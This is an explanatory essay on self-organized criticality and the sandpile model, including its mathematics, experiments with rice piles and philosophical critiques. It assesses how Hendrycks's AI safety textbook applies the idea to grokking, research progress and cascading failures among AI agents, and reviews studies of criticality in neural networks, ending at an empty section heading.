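# Self-organized criticality and the sandpile model in arguments about AI risk

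## How does a sandpile produce avalanches of every size?

Self-organized criticality is a proposed explanation of why some systems produce events of every size, with no special cause behind the large ones. On this account, such systems move by themselves to a critical point, the boundary between a state in which disturbances die out and one in which they grow without limit, and stay near it without anyone tuning them. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), three physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, introduced the idea in *Self-Organized Criticality*. They used the example of a pile of sand that is only just stable, so that a small disturbance may shift a little sand or a great deal. Researchers have since applied the idea to earthquakes, forest fires, solar flares, traffic jams and stock markets, and Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*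 applies it to AI systems and the organizations that build them.

### The model and a worked example

The sandpile model is simple enough to run by hand. Each site of a square grid holds a whole number of grains. One grain drops on a site chosen at random. If that site now holds four or more grains, it topples, losing four grains and passing one to each of its four neighbours. If a neighbour then holds four or more, it topples too. Sites on the edge have fewer than four neighbours, so some of the grains they lose fall off the grid. The next grain drops once every site holds three or fewer. An avalanche is all the topplings set off by one added grain, and its size is the number of topplings, so a site that topples twice counts twice.

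(The grains are a later and handier wording. The 1987 paper treats the number on each site as a local slope, or as the force on a pendulum joined to its neighbours by springs. The arithmetic is the same.)

In this example, a 3×3 grid starts with three grains on every site, the most it can hold while stable, and one more grain falls on the centre. "Edge site" here means the middle site of a side.

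| Event | Centre | Each edge site | Each corner | Topplings so far | Grains lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain lands on the centre | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre topples | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Four edge sites topple | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Four corners topple | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Centre topples again | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

One grain has caused ten topplings, and the pile has lost twelve grains. After the third row, the centre and the corners are both unstable. The table shows the corners toppling first, but the other order would give the same final grid and the same count. The next grain causes one toppling if it lands on an edge site and none if it lands anywhere else. The two grains are identical, so the difference in avalanche size comes from the arrangement they fall on.

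### Power laws and the branching ratio

To say "avalanches of every size" precisely takes a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For avalanches it reads

P(s) ∝ s^(−τ),

where P(s) is the probability of an avalanche of size s and the exponent τ (tau) sets how fast large ones become rare. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line of slope −τ. Human height has a typical value, and nobody is ten times taller than it. A power law has no such value: multiply the size by some factor and the frequency falls by the same ratio wherever one starts.

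The simplest process that gives such a law is a chain of failures in which each failure independently causes a random number of others. The branching ratio, σ, is the average number of failures that each failure directly causes. If σ is below 1, a single initial failure leads on average to a total of 1 + σ + σ² + … = 1/(1 − σ) failures, which is 10 when σ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If σ is above 1, the chain has some chance of never ending. At the critical value, σ = 1, every chain still ends eventually, but the average size is infinite, and the sizes of large chains follow a power law with τ = 3/2.

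To get the probability that an avalanche reaches at least size s, we sum over all sizes from s up, which lowers the exponent from 3/2 to 1/2. Since 100 to the power 1/2 is 10, avalanches at least 100 times larger are only 10 times rarer. If the power law holds up to some largest size, avalanches at least a hundredth of that size are rare but account for about nine tenths of all topplings.

The sandpile is more complicated than this because its topplings are not independent. In the 3×3 example, the centre toppled a second time because sites it had caused to topple sent grains back to it. Exponents on a two-dimensional grid therefore differ from 3/2.

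### What holds the pile near its critical point

A nuclear reactor in steady operation also has a branching ratio of 1, so each fission leads, on average, to one more. It stays there because operators and control systems move neutron-absorbing rods in and out. Similarly, magnets and fluids reach their critical points when an experimenter sets the temperature or pressure to exactly the right value. The sandpile reaches its critical point without anyone adjusting it. Bak and his co-authors drew this contrast, which was the new part of their claim.

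The pile regulates how crowded it is through feedback, without an operator. Every added grain raises the average number of grains per site, and only losses at the boundary lower it. Avalanches on a crowded pile tend to run far, reach the boundary and shed grains, while those on a sparse pile tend to stop early and shed few, so the pile fills up again. The 3×3 grid went through half of this cycle in one step, when its average fell from 3 grains per site to about 1.8. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015), a review by five physicists who have worked with the idea, reports that the average fluctuates less as the grid grows, until a very large pile sits almost exactly at one value. The reviewers caution that the causation can also be described the other way round, with small avalanches causing the crowding, and that simulations suggest further subtleties.

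For large grids that value is 17/8, or 2.125 grains per site, well under the three that a stable site can hold. A pile at its critical point is thus not a pile in which every site is about to go. If every site were on the brink, one push would spread everywhere, as it did in the worked example, and that arrangement destroys itself. The 1987 argument is that toppling continues until enough sites have moved back from the brink to interrupt the spread, and stops at the point where a disturbance can only just no longer travel without limit. (In one dimension the pile does settle with every site on the brink. Each new grain simply runs down the slope and off the end, which is why nobody studies that version for its avalanches.)

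Large avalanches have to happen because, once the pile has settled, one grain must leave on average for each grain that arrives. A toppling moves four grains one step each, in four different directions, so each grain follows a random walk, which takes on the order of L² steps to leave a grid L sites wide. The average avalanche must therefore involve on the order of L² topplings, so doubling the width quadruples the average. Since the average avalanche size is 1/(1 − σ), the branching ratio σ falls short of 1 by something like 1/L².

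The sandpile needs both an outlet and slow loading. Without an outlet, grains would accumulate until the toppling never stopped. Slow loading, or slow driving, means adding stress slowly enough that each avalanche ends before the next begins. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988) pointed out in *Self-organized criticality* that when loading is too fast, avalanches overlap and the pile moves above its critical slope. The model ensures slow driving by adding a grain only when everything is still. Some physicists have objected that this waiting is itself a kind of tuning, since it requires a "babysitter" who watches the pile and decides when to add more.

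### The 1987 results and the claim about noise

In their small original simulations, Bak and colleagues started from random arrangements far too steep to be stable, let them collapse, then nudged single sites and counted how many others each nudge affected. On a 50×50 grid, averaged over 200 samples, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 0.98 over about a hundredfold range. A 20×20×20 lattice gave 1.35. The 1988 paper reported exponents of 1.0 in two dimensions and 1.37 in three. It also added the run that most resembles the popular picture, in which a 50×50 grid started flat and filled up one unit at a time. The avalanche sizes in that run were indistinguishable from those of the collapsed piles, which is decent evidence that the pile reaches the same state whether it starts too steep or flat. Cutting a tenth of the links between sites did not detectably change the exponent.

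Later work casts doubt on the original numbers. Manna, in *Sandpile Models of Self-Organized Criticality*, lists estimates of 1.20, 1.27 and 1.29 for the two-dimensional exponent, and mentions an argument that no single exponent describes the sizes. On those estimates, avalanches of at least a given size are only about two and a half to four times as common as avalanches at least 100 times that size. After many larger simulations, Watkins and colleagues conclude that the original model turns out "not to display much of that notorious Criticality after all". They find clearer examples in related models. In one, which Manna devised, toppling grains move to randomly chosen neighbours. In another, the Oslo model of a rice pile, the slope at which a site topples changes at random after each toppling. Both show stable exponents and a critical point that the pile approaches on its own, so they support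 the mechanism even though the original model does not show it clearly.

The claim in the paper's subtitle, "An Explanation of 1/f Noise", has not held up. In 1/f noise, the power of fluctuations is inversely proportional to their frequency, so slow ones are stronger than fast ones. Physicists have reported it in resistors, starlight and the flow of the Nile. The argument was that avalanches of all sizes have a full range of durations, and that adding many of them together gives a signal that fluctuates on every time scale. Even the original figures fit loosely, with power falling roughly as 1/f^1.1 in three dimensions but as 1/f^1.58 in two. In 1989 Henrik Jensen and co-workers corrected the sandpile's spectrum to 1/f², which an ordinary random walk produces without a critical point. The reviewers, Jensen among them, say that 1/f noise probably no longer motivates the field. In *The Physics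 of Fractals*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1987 paper, Pruessner says the link looks in hindsight like an attempt to give a very novel idea some context.

### What it takes to show this in a real system

Many people have claimed self-organized criticality because a plot of event sizes on logarithmic axes looked straight, but such a plot is weak evidence. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, can also look straight over a couple of orders of magnitude. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) sets out a stricter procedure. The analyst estimates the exponent and the size above which the power law is supposed to hold, then generates artificial data from the fitted law to test whether the real data deviate from it more than chance allows. Finally, the analyst compares the power law with alternatives such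 as the lognormal and the exponential by how probable each makes the data.

Winning that contest establishes a power law and no more. Watkins and colleagues give the example of a surface on which grains land at random while simple diffusion smooths it out. The patches that rise above a given height have power-law sizes, and yet the model has no thresholds and no avalanches. So two further tests matter. The largest event should grow with the size of the system, because at a critical point nothing except the system's own boundary limits an avalanche; if a system ten times larger has the same maximum, something else is doing the limiting. And the system should return to the critical point by itself after something moves it away. (Strictly, the theory also calls for power-law correlations between distant places and times. These are so hard to measure that researchers mostly make do with event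 sizes.)

Experiments with real sand have mostly failed to match the theory. In an early one that Manna describes, a semicircular drum holding the grains turned slowly while a sensor recorded those that fell out. The theory predicts a power law, but the record showed a broad peak, which means that slides came at a characteristic interval. Held and colleagues (1990), in *Experimental study of critical mass fluctuations in an evolving sandpile*, dropped single grains on a pile and found that avalanches fitted the theory for small piles but not for large ones, although the theory's predictions should become more accurate as piles grow. *Patterns and Collective Behavior in Granular Media* raises one likely reason, which is that sand starts to slide at a steeper angle than the one at which it comes to rest. A big slide therefore leaves the pile well below the critical slope, and the pile must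 then build up again.

In *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice* (1996), Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and colleagues compared grains of different shapes and found self-organized criticality with elongated grains but not with rounder ones. They concluded that self-organized criticality depends on how the grains dissipate energy and is less universal than its inventors had supposed.

In the fullest test, *Experimental study of self organized criticality on a three dimensional pile of rice*, Aegerter, Lőrincz and colleagues fed long-grained rice onto a pile about a metre square and photographed its surface every 30 seconds. Avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.2. In patches from 50 to 600 millimetres wide, the size of the largest avalanche grew roughly as the square of the patch's width. When the researchers started piles well below the critical angle, the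 steepest local slope climbed towards its critical value without anyone adjusting it, at a rate close to the one theory predicted from the avalanche measurements.

Experiments by Denisov and colleagues (2012) on piles of rice, lentils, quinoa and mung beans, reported in *Relation between self-organized criticality and grain aspect ratio in granular piles*, show why the extra tests matter. Three of the four appeared to have power-law avalanches, but only rice also passed the test of system size and showed the expected relation between its exponents. Even elongated grains don't always produce this result. When Ahlgren and colleagues (2002) heaped them into a cone for *Anomalous Transport in Conical Granular Piles*, the avalanches had a characteristic size.

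Some systems resemble self-organized criticality but don't meet its definition. Watkins and colleagues discuss a 2006 study of rainfall by Peters and Neelin, in which rain picks up abruptly at a certain level of water vapour and fluctuates most strongly there, much as a magnet does at its critical temperature. But the amount of vapour in the atmosphere varies on both sides of that level and never settles there.

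### A family of models or a theory of nature?

Bak later wrote a popular book called *How Nature Works*, and others made similarly broad claims. In *Self-organised criticality*, the philosopher Roman Frigg (2003) argues that self-organized criticality is not a general theory in the way thermodynamics is. Researchers apply thermodynamics to an engine by showing that the engine obeys its principles, but they apply self-organized criticality to a new field by taking the mathematics of a known model and giving its symbols new meanings. Bak remarked that his model of evolution becomes a model of earthquakes "simply by a change in terminology". The applications therefore share a formal analogy, and we can't learn about the world from equations alone. For example, linear equations are used to study springs, unemployment and learning, but linearity is not considered a theory of all three.

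Frigg also objects that most of the models misrepresent their subjects. The sandpile model ignores inertia, and adding inertia makes the criticality disappear. This would explain why only elongated grains behave as the model predicts, since they barely keep rolling. The evolution model replaces the least fit species with one of random fitness, and matching the statistics of the fossil record does not make that a description of natural selection. Frigg still considers the models useful as sketches, which exaggerate one feature to make it visible. They have also changed how people think. Earthquake researchers used to look for what was special about large quakes, but the sandpile model made it respectable to suppose that a large quake starts like a small one and happens not to stop.

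Watkins and colleagues reply partly by defending a narrower claim, the original proposal that *some* systems tune themselves to a critical point. They reject the belief that every fractal or every power law comes about this way. The original proposal holds up in computer models and in a few experiments. They allow that earthquakes, solar flares and rainfall may be instances, but concede Frigg's point about ubiquity, saying that the phenomenon is "almost certainly not ubiquitous". They also admit that no complete theory of it exists, though they doubt that anyone has a more successful approach to events that spread across many scales.

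Defenders answer the charge that their models are false by citing universality, the well-tested finding that very different materials share the same exponents at their critical points. They share them because only a few broad features of their interactions matter there. If a real system is critical, a crude model with the right features can therefore get its exponents right. But universality helps only at a critical point, and whether a system reaches one can depend on details, as it depended on grain shape in piles of rice.

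## What does Hendrycks's textbook argue about AI from this idea?

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives self-organized criticality about two pages in a chapter on complex systems in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. He defines a complex system as one with many connected parts whose joint behaviour nobody can, in practice, work out by studying the parts separately. Because the line between simple and complex is blurred, he lists seven hallmarks instead of giving a strict test. Self-organized criticality is one, and the others are emergence, feedback and nonlinearity, self-organization, distributed functionality, scalable structure and adaptive behaviour. He concludes that deep learning systems, meaning neural networks with many layers, show all seven, and he also looks for the hallmarks in AI companies, research institutes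 and politics. He argues more broadly that making AI safe is not like repairing a watch, whose workings a person can fully understand.

### From critical mass to bursts of progress

The passage on criticality (pages 253 to 255) starts with nuclear fission. Below the critical mass a chain reaction dies out, and above it the reaction keeps growing. At the critical mass, one fission can start a chain of any size. Hendrycks concludes that a system at its critical point is "optimally sensitive", since a small event there can have the widest range of effects.

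Hendrycks next describes the sandpile. If the pile is shallower than its critical slope, an extra grain does little except make it taller. Once the pile reaches that slope, an extra grain can cause an avalanche of any size, including one that brings down the whole pile. He then writes that when water is at its freezing point, a crystal that forms in one place can spread through all the liquid, which is why a bottle of very cold beer can freeze when someone knocks it against a table.

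Hendrycks's first AI example is grokking, a network's late and fairly abrupt shift from memorizing its training examples to handling new ones correctly. In the study he cites, networks learned to fill in blanks in tables of letters. Their accuracy on new cases stayed near zero for the first 100,000 training steps and was close to 100% by one million. He says this "could be viewed as a critical point".

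He ends with punctuated equilibrium, the theory that evolution consists of long periods of little change interrupted by short bursts of rapid change. He says an ecosystem can drift slowly towards a critical point, where a geological event or a chance mutation sets off changes that many species must adapt to. He suggests that AI development sometimes follows a similar pattern. His examples of bursts are generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and self-supervised learning in vision, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures.

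Later in the chapter he applies the idea to research organizations. He says on page 261 that they often concentrate on one important problem until a breakthrough moves them into a new paradigm, so long stretches of small advances alternate with short periods of fast progress. On page 262 he applies it to campaigns for AI safety policies. Policymakers may ignore a cause until support reaches a critical level, and society may organize itself towards that level and stay there. Even then, the change may have to wait until politicians have no other urgent issue to deal with. He advises campaigners to keep up momentum through the quiet years and not to expect to know which effort made the difference, because an early campaign may contribute to the success of a later one that gets the credit.

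Of Hendrycks's AI examples, only the one about advocacy uses both parts of the idea, the critical point and the tendency of a system to move there on its own. All of the AI examples concern some kind of progress (a new ability, a scientific breakthrough or a change in the law) rather than an accident that spreads.

### How well the examples fit

A nuclear reactor is critical but not self-organized, because operators hold it at its critical point. It also shows that a critical system can be uneventful, since huge numbers of fission chains overlap at any moment and the long and short ones average out into steady power. Separate avalanches of very different sizes are visible only if the system is also driven slowly, a condition Hendrycks doesn't mention.

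His account of the sandpile leaves out the feedback that holds it near the critical slope. His description of the whole pile collapsing is also misleading, because on a large grid even an avalanche that crosses from one side to the other rearranges the pile but leaves it about as full as before.

The beer is the weakest of the physical examples. Water freezes through an abrupt phase change, and a supercooled liquid (one that is still liquid below its freezing point) starts to freeze by nucleation. A tiny crystal gains energy from its volume but pays a cost for its surface. For a spherical crystal of radius r, the change in free energy is

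ΔG = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g,

where γ is the cost per unit of surface and g is the gain per unit of volume. Below a radius of 2γ/g, further growth costs energy and the crystal tends to melt. Above that radius, growth releases energy and the crystal keeps growing. Exactly at the freezing point g is zero, so the required radius is infinite and no crystal can take over. Ice and water just coexist. The beer freezes because it is several degrees colder than that, and the knock helps a large enough crystal to form.

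A critical system produces many middle-sized events, which an observer could see before a large one. The beer produces almost none, because crystals in it either vanish or spread through the bottle. Water does have a critical point in the physicist's sense, at about 374 °C and 218 times atmospheric pressure, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable and the density fluctuates over a wide range of scales.

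Hendrycks introduces grokking as an ability that appears when networks are "scaled up", but the study measured the effect of more training steps, not larger networks. He has examples that do involve size, such as language models that suddenly manage three-digit arithmetic, but he treats them under emergence. The jump in grokking is also less sudden than it sounds. Going from 100,000 steps to a million takes 900,000 steps, so the rise may have lasted up to nine times as long as the flat stretch before it, though the two look more alike in length on a logarithmic axis. A network that has learned the task also stays on the far side of the change, whereas a self-organized critical system would keep returning to the boundary and would produce events of many sizes there.

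Hendrycks could fairly reply that he is offering a vocabulary. He says on page 247 that thinking in terms of complex systems cannot fully explain neural networks, but gives people better words for discussing them and some general lessons about hazards. He uses "critical point" and "tipping point" interchangeably, and the beer is at a tipping point in the everyday sense. Popular introductions often use freezing water too. His wording about grokking is cautious. For students with no background in physics, a loose analogy that makes them expect abrupt changes may do more good than harm.

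This defence works better for the examples than for the conclusions. Hendrycks also writes that complex systems "often maintain themselves near critical points", which is a claim about how the world works. On page 260 he says he has shown that deep learning systems have all seven hallmarks. His evidence for this hallmark is a remark about bursts of progress and a single experiment that could be viewed as showing a critical point.

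### What the chapter does not take from the sandpile

Hendrycks says that avalanches can be any size but doesn't say how often each size occurs. The frequency is the most useful part for anyone thinking about risk, because large avalanches could be one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Including it would have taken little space. *Self-organized criticality in Politics, Evolution and War*, a short physics course note from the University of Toronto, gives the power law in one sentence, while calling the whole idea "sometimes-overhyped".

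The chapter discusses a different kind of power law on pages 257 and 258, one that relates a property of a system to the system's size. Across mammals and birds, for example, metabolic rate grows as body mass to the power 3/4, so an animal five times heavier than another uses about 3.3 times as much energy. In cities, the length of roads and pipes grows as population to the power 0.85, while crime and cases of flu grow as population to the power 1.15. A city with twice the population of another therefore has about 1.8 times as much infrastructure and 2.2 times as much crime.

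Hendrycks's AI example is the formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to the performance of language models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the model's size, D is the amount of training data, and E is the lowest loss any model could reach. The formula predicts the average performance of a model of a given size. It doesn't cover how often models fail or how far the failures spread, so combining it with the sandpile passage doesn't give a long-tailed distribution of accidents.

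The five lessons for AI safety on pages 265 to 269 do not rely on criticality either. Hendrycks argues that theory alone will not reveal every hazard, so some trial and error is necessary; that a system may come to pursue a subgoal at the expense of its original goal; and that a safe system may not stay safe when it grows. He still recommends starting with small, safe systems and enlarging them cautiously, since people rarely succeed in building a large complex system from scratch. He also warns against relying on human supervisors, who make mistakes and may be too slow. The lesson about growth is closest to the sandpile, because it covers abilities that appear suddenly at a certain size, but it depends on emergence and would hold even if no AI system were near a critical point.

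These lessons have other sources. Several are maxims from John Gall's *The Systems Bible*, which is on the chapter's reading list on the book's website (Hendrycks, 2024). Bak is not on the list. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside had already applied the maxims to AI in a series of online posts in 2022. They also listed seven ways in which deep learning resembles other complex systems, but criticality was not one of them. They used a related idea, the "edge of chaos", as a guide to choosing research problems. They argued that the best problems lie between areas so confused that nobody can make progress and areas so orderly that others have already done the easy work. One example is inventing a way to measure a vague problem. This was advice on how to have an unusually large influence, and it did not depend on AI systems being critical.

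Jacob Steinhardt, in whose lab Hendrycks was a doctoral student, made a similar case in 2023, based mainly on emergence and feedback. New roads can attract drivers until traffic is as bad as before, and he expects attempts to control neural networks to fail in similar ways. He recommended deploying a variety of models, avoiding feedback loops that rapidly increase their abilities, and not building some systems. His argument and recommendations also don't depend on a critical point.

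### The argument about sudden large failures

In its chapter on safety engineering (pages 217 to 235), the textbook argues that sudden large failures should be expected. Hendrycks calls rare events with very large effects tail events, and gives the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as examples. To show their importance, he adds a single event with an impact of 10,000 to a collection of mostly small events. The median impact stays at 3, but the mean rises from about 4 to about 14.

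Small errors in estimating the chance of such an event can reverse a decision. In his example, a lottery ticket wins $15 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses $10,000 in the remaining one, so it is worth about $5 on average. If the ticket instead loses in three cases out of 1,000, it is worth about minus $15 on average.

Hendrycks judges whether a system is prone to tail events by asking whether one part can quickly affect many others and whether a single event can "trigger a cascade". He thinks AI could create such a system. If AI agents take over many decisions and respond to one another, one agent's mistake could lead others to make harmful decisions, and if they control weapons, the result could be a "flash war". He also warns against waiting for more evidence. Most new observations will be of small events, and he thinks we can learn little from these about the rare large ones. By the time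 a large one happens, it may be too late, so he wants more investment in safety research now.

Hendrycks explains why connected systems have long tails by appealing to multiplicative processes, in which effects multiply instead of adding up. He doesn't mention critical points. The argument below is a reconstruction that combines ideas from the two chapters in a way Hendrycks doesn't.

1. AI systems, the organizations that build them and the societies that use them are complex systems.
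2. Complex systems often move to a critical point without anyone tuning them, and stay near it.
3. Near a critical point, a small event can set off a chain of events of any size.
4. AI agents that respond to one another's decisions can pass on one another's errors.
5. Where failures can be of any size, a record of small ones does not show that large ones are unlikely, and waiting for more evidence may mean waiting too long.

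Hendrycks concludes that a small error by one AI agent could set off a very large failure, so developers and governments should prepare for such a failure now, even if every failure so far has been small.

Hendrycks reaches this practical advice in the tail-events chapter without using the sandpile model. Criticality would add a reason to expect cascades of every size, which connections alone do not provide. Suppose each agent can influence 100 others, and each of them has a 0.5% chance of copying an error. The branching ratio is then 0.5, and an error leads on average to a cascade of two errors, counting the first. At 0.9%, the average is ten. Above 1%, a cascade has some chance of spreading until it runs out of agents. A densely connected society of AI agents could thus be well below or well above the critical value of 1. The claim that complex systems move to a critical point by themselves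 (premise 2) would explain why the ratio should be close to 1.

The same claim undermines part of Hendrycks's warning about delay, the idea that small failures teach us little about large ones. If failures followed a power law, an analyst could estimate the exponent from the common small failures and extrapolate to the rare large ones, up to the largest size the system allows. This would give the rate of large failures but not their timing, so delay could still be disastrous.

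The premise about critical points also needs its own evidence. Hendrycks says only that complex systems "often" stay near them, which leaves open whether AI systems do. He can't settle this by pointing out that AI systems are complex, because criticality is one of the hallmarks he uses to judge them complex. His evidence from grokking doesn't settle it either, because grokking happens inside a single network during training, while the feared cascade would spread through many deployed systems. Even for single networks, self-organization is an open question. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) reports that criticality governs computation in deep networks, but leaves to future work whether local processes alone could bring the networks to criticality.

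The textbook has better material for this premise in its account of how accidents develop. Hendrycks describes Sidney Dekker's theory that organizations drift into failure through small changes that each seem harmless. He also describes Jens Rasmussen's view that an organization can migrate across the boundary of safe operation, after which an ordinary mistake may cause an accident. An AI company that trims its testing a little with every release, under pressure from competitors, would fit both descriptions, and its gradual loss of safety would resemble the slow loading of a sandpile. The parallel would be complete only if accidents relieved the pressure, for instance by making the company restore the testing it had cut, and the company then began drifting again. Hendrycks does not make this connection, and drift alone would not keep a company near the boundary, because the company could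 continue past it.

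## Is there evidence that AI systems organize themselves to a critical point?

Researchers have found sudden changes in neural networks, and a few have found good signs of a critical point. None of the studies below shows an AI system that organizes itself to a critical point in its ordinary operation. A system can change suddenly without being at a critical point, as a pan of water does when it boils, and it can be at a critical point without having organized itself, as a nuclear reactor is.

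### Sudden jumps in single models

Hendrycks cites a 2022 study of grokking in which Power and colleagues trained networks on half the entries in a table. The networks reproduced that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, long before they could fill in the rest.

The change is less sudden inside the network. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network does addition modulo 113 (arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 112, like hours on a clock). The network represents the numbers as angles and adds them as rotations. The researchers found that this mechanism improved steadily during training while accuracy on new cases still looked flat. Accuracy jumped late, as training removed the memorized answers.

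A similar dispute arose over the size of models. In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed abilities that small language models lacked and large ones had, such as arithmetic with several digits, and called them emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95% as it grows. Its chance of getting a five-digit answer entirely right then rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers turned some of the jumps into smooth curves. Anyone who needs the whole answer still sees a jump, but that jump is weak evidence that anything abrupt happened in the model.

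Physicists distinguish a true transition from a merely steep curve by repeating the experiment at several sizes. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, using addition modulo a prime p, with p as the size of the system. They trained 6,500 networks of the same design across 13 primes and ten different fractions of the addition table, and measured how concentrated each network's internal activity was in a few main patterns. As p grew, the change became sharper. A statistic that should have the same value at every size at a true boundary did so when the networks were trained on about 39% of the table. A second round with primes up to 397 put the boundary at about 42%. The peak in variation between runs also grew with size, with no sign of levelling off.

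This is decent evidence that grokking has a real boundary, although Bi and colleagues compared their result with only one simple curve that levels off. They could not determine whether the change is continuous, as at a critical point, or abrupt, as in freezing. Results for the two largest primes hinted at an abrupt change, which would make grokking more like Hendrycks's bottle of beer than the sandpile. Either way, the researchers found the boundary by varying the fraction of the table used for training. The network has no influence over that fraction, so it does not bring itself to the boundary.

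In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) goes further and claims that grokking exhibits self-organized criticality. The avalanches Wang measures come from a probe added to the training. The probe feeds the gradient, the list of proposed adjustments to the network's parameters, into an earthquake model related to the sandpile. Each parameter whose adjustment is among the largest tenth passes 30% of that adjustment to its neighbours on an arbitrary graph, which may push some of them over the threshold too. Wang then measures how the largest avalanche grows with the number of parameters N, expressing the growth as N^D.

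In networks learning XOR, a logical function with only four possible inputs, D rose from 0.90 before the jump to 1.20 after it. This means that when a network had ten times as many parameters, its largest avalanche was about 8 times as large before the jump and 16 times as large after it. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) reports that D instead fell from 1.12 to 0.92 in small networks doing modular addition.

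Replacing the gradient with random numbers gives a D of about 1. This is roughly as expected, because the probe always starts with a tenth of the parameters over the threshold, so a network ten times larger starts with ten times as many. Wang accepts that a value of 1 proves nothing, and relies instead on D crossing 1 when grokking happens. But D crosses upwards in one task and downwards in the other, which makes the criterion easy to satisfy. The XOR networks also train and test on the same four inputs, so they are never tested on new cases. The measure may still have a practical use, since it separated runs that later grokked from runs that never did, 100 to 200 passes through the data before the jump.

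Wang describes a "brief critical reorganization rather than sustained criticality", so even on Wang's reading, the result is not self-organized criticality in the sandpile's sense. Wang also says that the avalanches at any one network size span less than about a thirtyfold range, which is too narrow for a reliable power-law fit.

### Signals inside neural networks

The branching ratio has a counterpart in neural networks, where a signal passes from layer to layer and fades if the connections are weak or grows if they are strong. Designers have reason to start a network near the boundary between fading and growth, because very deep networks are hard to train if the signal disappears or becomes too large.

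Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, found this literature's clearest signs of a critical point. They sent signals through untrained networks 3,000 layers deep and collected about four million avalanches, each lasting as long as the signal stayed stronger than it was at the input. The avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than a thousandfold range, with an exponent of 1.34, and the durations followed another with an exponent of 1.53. At a critical point, these two exponents also determine how average size grows with duration. The predicted exponent for that growth was 1.59 and the measured one was 1.53. A match like this is less likely to occur by accident than a power law alone.

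But the networks did not reach this point on their own. The researchers set the spread of the random connection strengths just above its critical value, and for each width they chose the setting that gave the straightest plot. They do not generally expect trained networks to remain near criticality, because a task introduces its own characteristic scales.

*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* compared 80 image-recognition models released over about a decade and found that the more accurate ones tended to be closer to the critical point, though all of them were on the side where signals grow. One could call this a kind of self-organization, because designers were selecting for accuracy and not aiming at a critical point. But the selection acted across successive designs, and it gives no reason to think that an individual network, once trained and released, would return to the critical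 point after a disturbance.

The same researchers later tested whether a network could reach the critical point on its own. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) trained networks with nine hidden layers to recognize handwritten digits. Ordinary training pushed the networks steadily away from the critical point. The researchers then added a rule, much like the feedback in the sandpile, that strengthens some of a neuron's incoming connections if it responds too little to different images and weakens them if it responds too much. With the rule alone, networks that began with connections far too weak or far too strong all ended up at the critical point.

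This shows that self-organized criticality is possible in an artificial network, but somebody has to build it in. The rule also contains something close to a set point. It compares each neuron's activity with the average activity of the input, so when it works, the signal leaves the network about as strong as it entered. Vock and Meisel define this as a branching ratio of 1. A separate measure, of how fast small differences between inputs grow, also reached its critical value. When they ran the rule alongside ordinary training, strengthening it kept the network closer to the critical point but made it worse at recognizing digits, so developers have little reason to adopt the rule in this form.

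Ren and Feng (2026) report another possible case in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They studied networks that read film reviews one word at a time and judge whether they are favourable. They defined an avalanche as an unbroken run of steps in which at least one unit was unusually active. In the smallest networks, with eight units, the branching ratio climbed towards the critical value of 1 during training, although the networks were not trained to approach it. It reached about 0.9 around the time they performed best.

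The ratio stops well short of 1, though, and larger networks, with up to 128 units, had lower ratios, whereas a sandpile's ratio gets closer to 1 as the pile grows. The exponent of the power law also changed substantially with the threshold that Ren and Feng chose for "unusually active". In addition, the driving is not slow, because each word arrives without waiting for activity from the previous one to die down.

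Other claims rest on power laws in quantities that are not events. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports that connection strengths gradually come to follow a power law during training, and interprets the early part of training as rapid self-organization. But connection strengths alone do not show how far a disturbance spreads.

In ordinary writing, the statistical link between two words weakens roughly as a power of the distance between them. Some researchers have suspected that language models reproduce this pattern because they operate near a critical point. The setting that may control this is the sampling temperature, which determines how often a model picks less likely words. Earlier studies of the older models GPT-2 and Pythia reported critical temperatures, below which the text was repetitive and above which it was incoherent. But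 because a person sets the temperature, even a firm result of this kind would show tuning rather than self-organization.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, showed that the power law may not need a critical temperature. They built an artificial language in which each text grows from a single symbol through ten levels of branching, like a topic that splits into subtopics and finally into words. Two words at distance r typically share an ancestor about log₂ r levels up. If the link between them shrinks by a factor q with every extra level, its strength is

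q^(log₂ r) = r^(log₂ q),

which is a power law in r. With q = 1/4, for instance, doubling the distance cuts the link to a quarter. In simulations the power law survived at every temperature they tried. The artificial language says nothing direct about GPT-2, but it does mean that power-law correlations in a model's text are poor evidence of criticality.

### Cascades among AI agents

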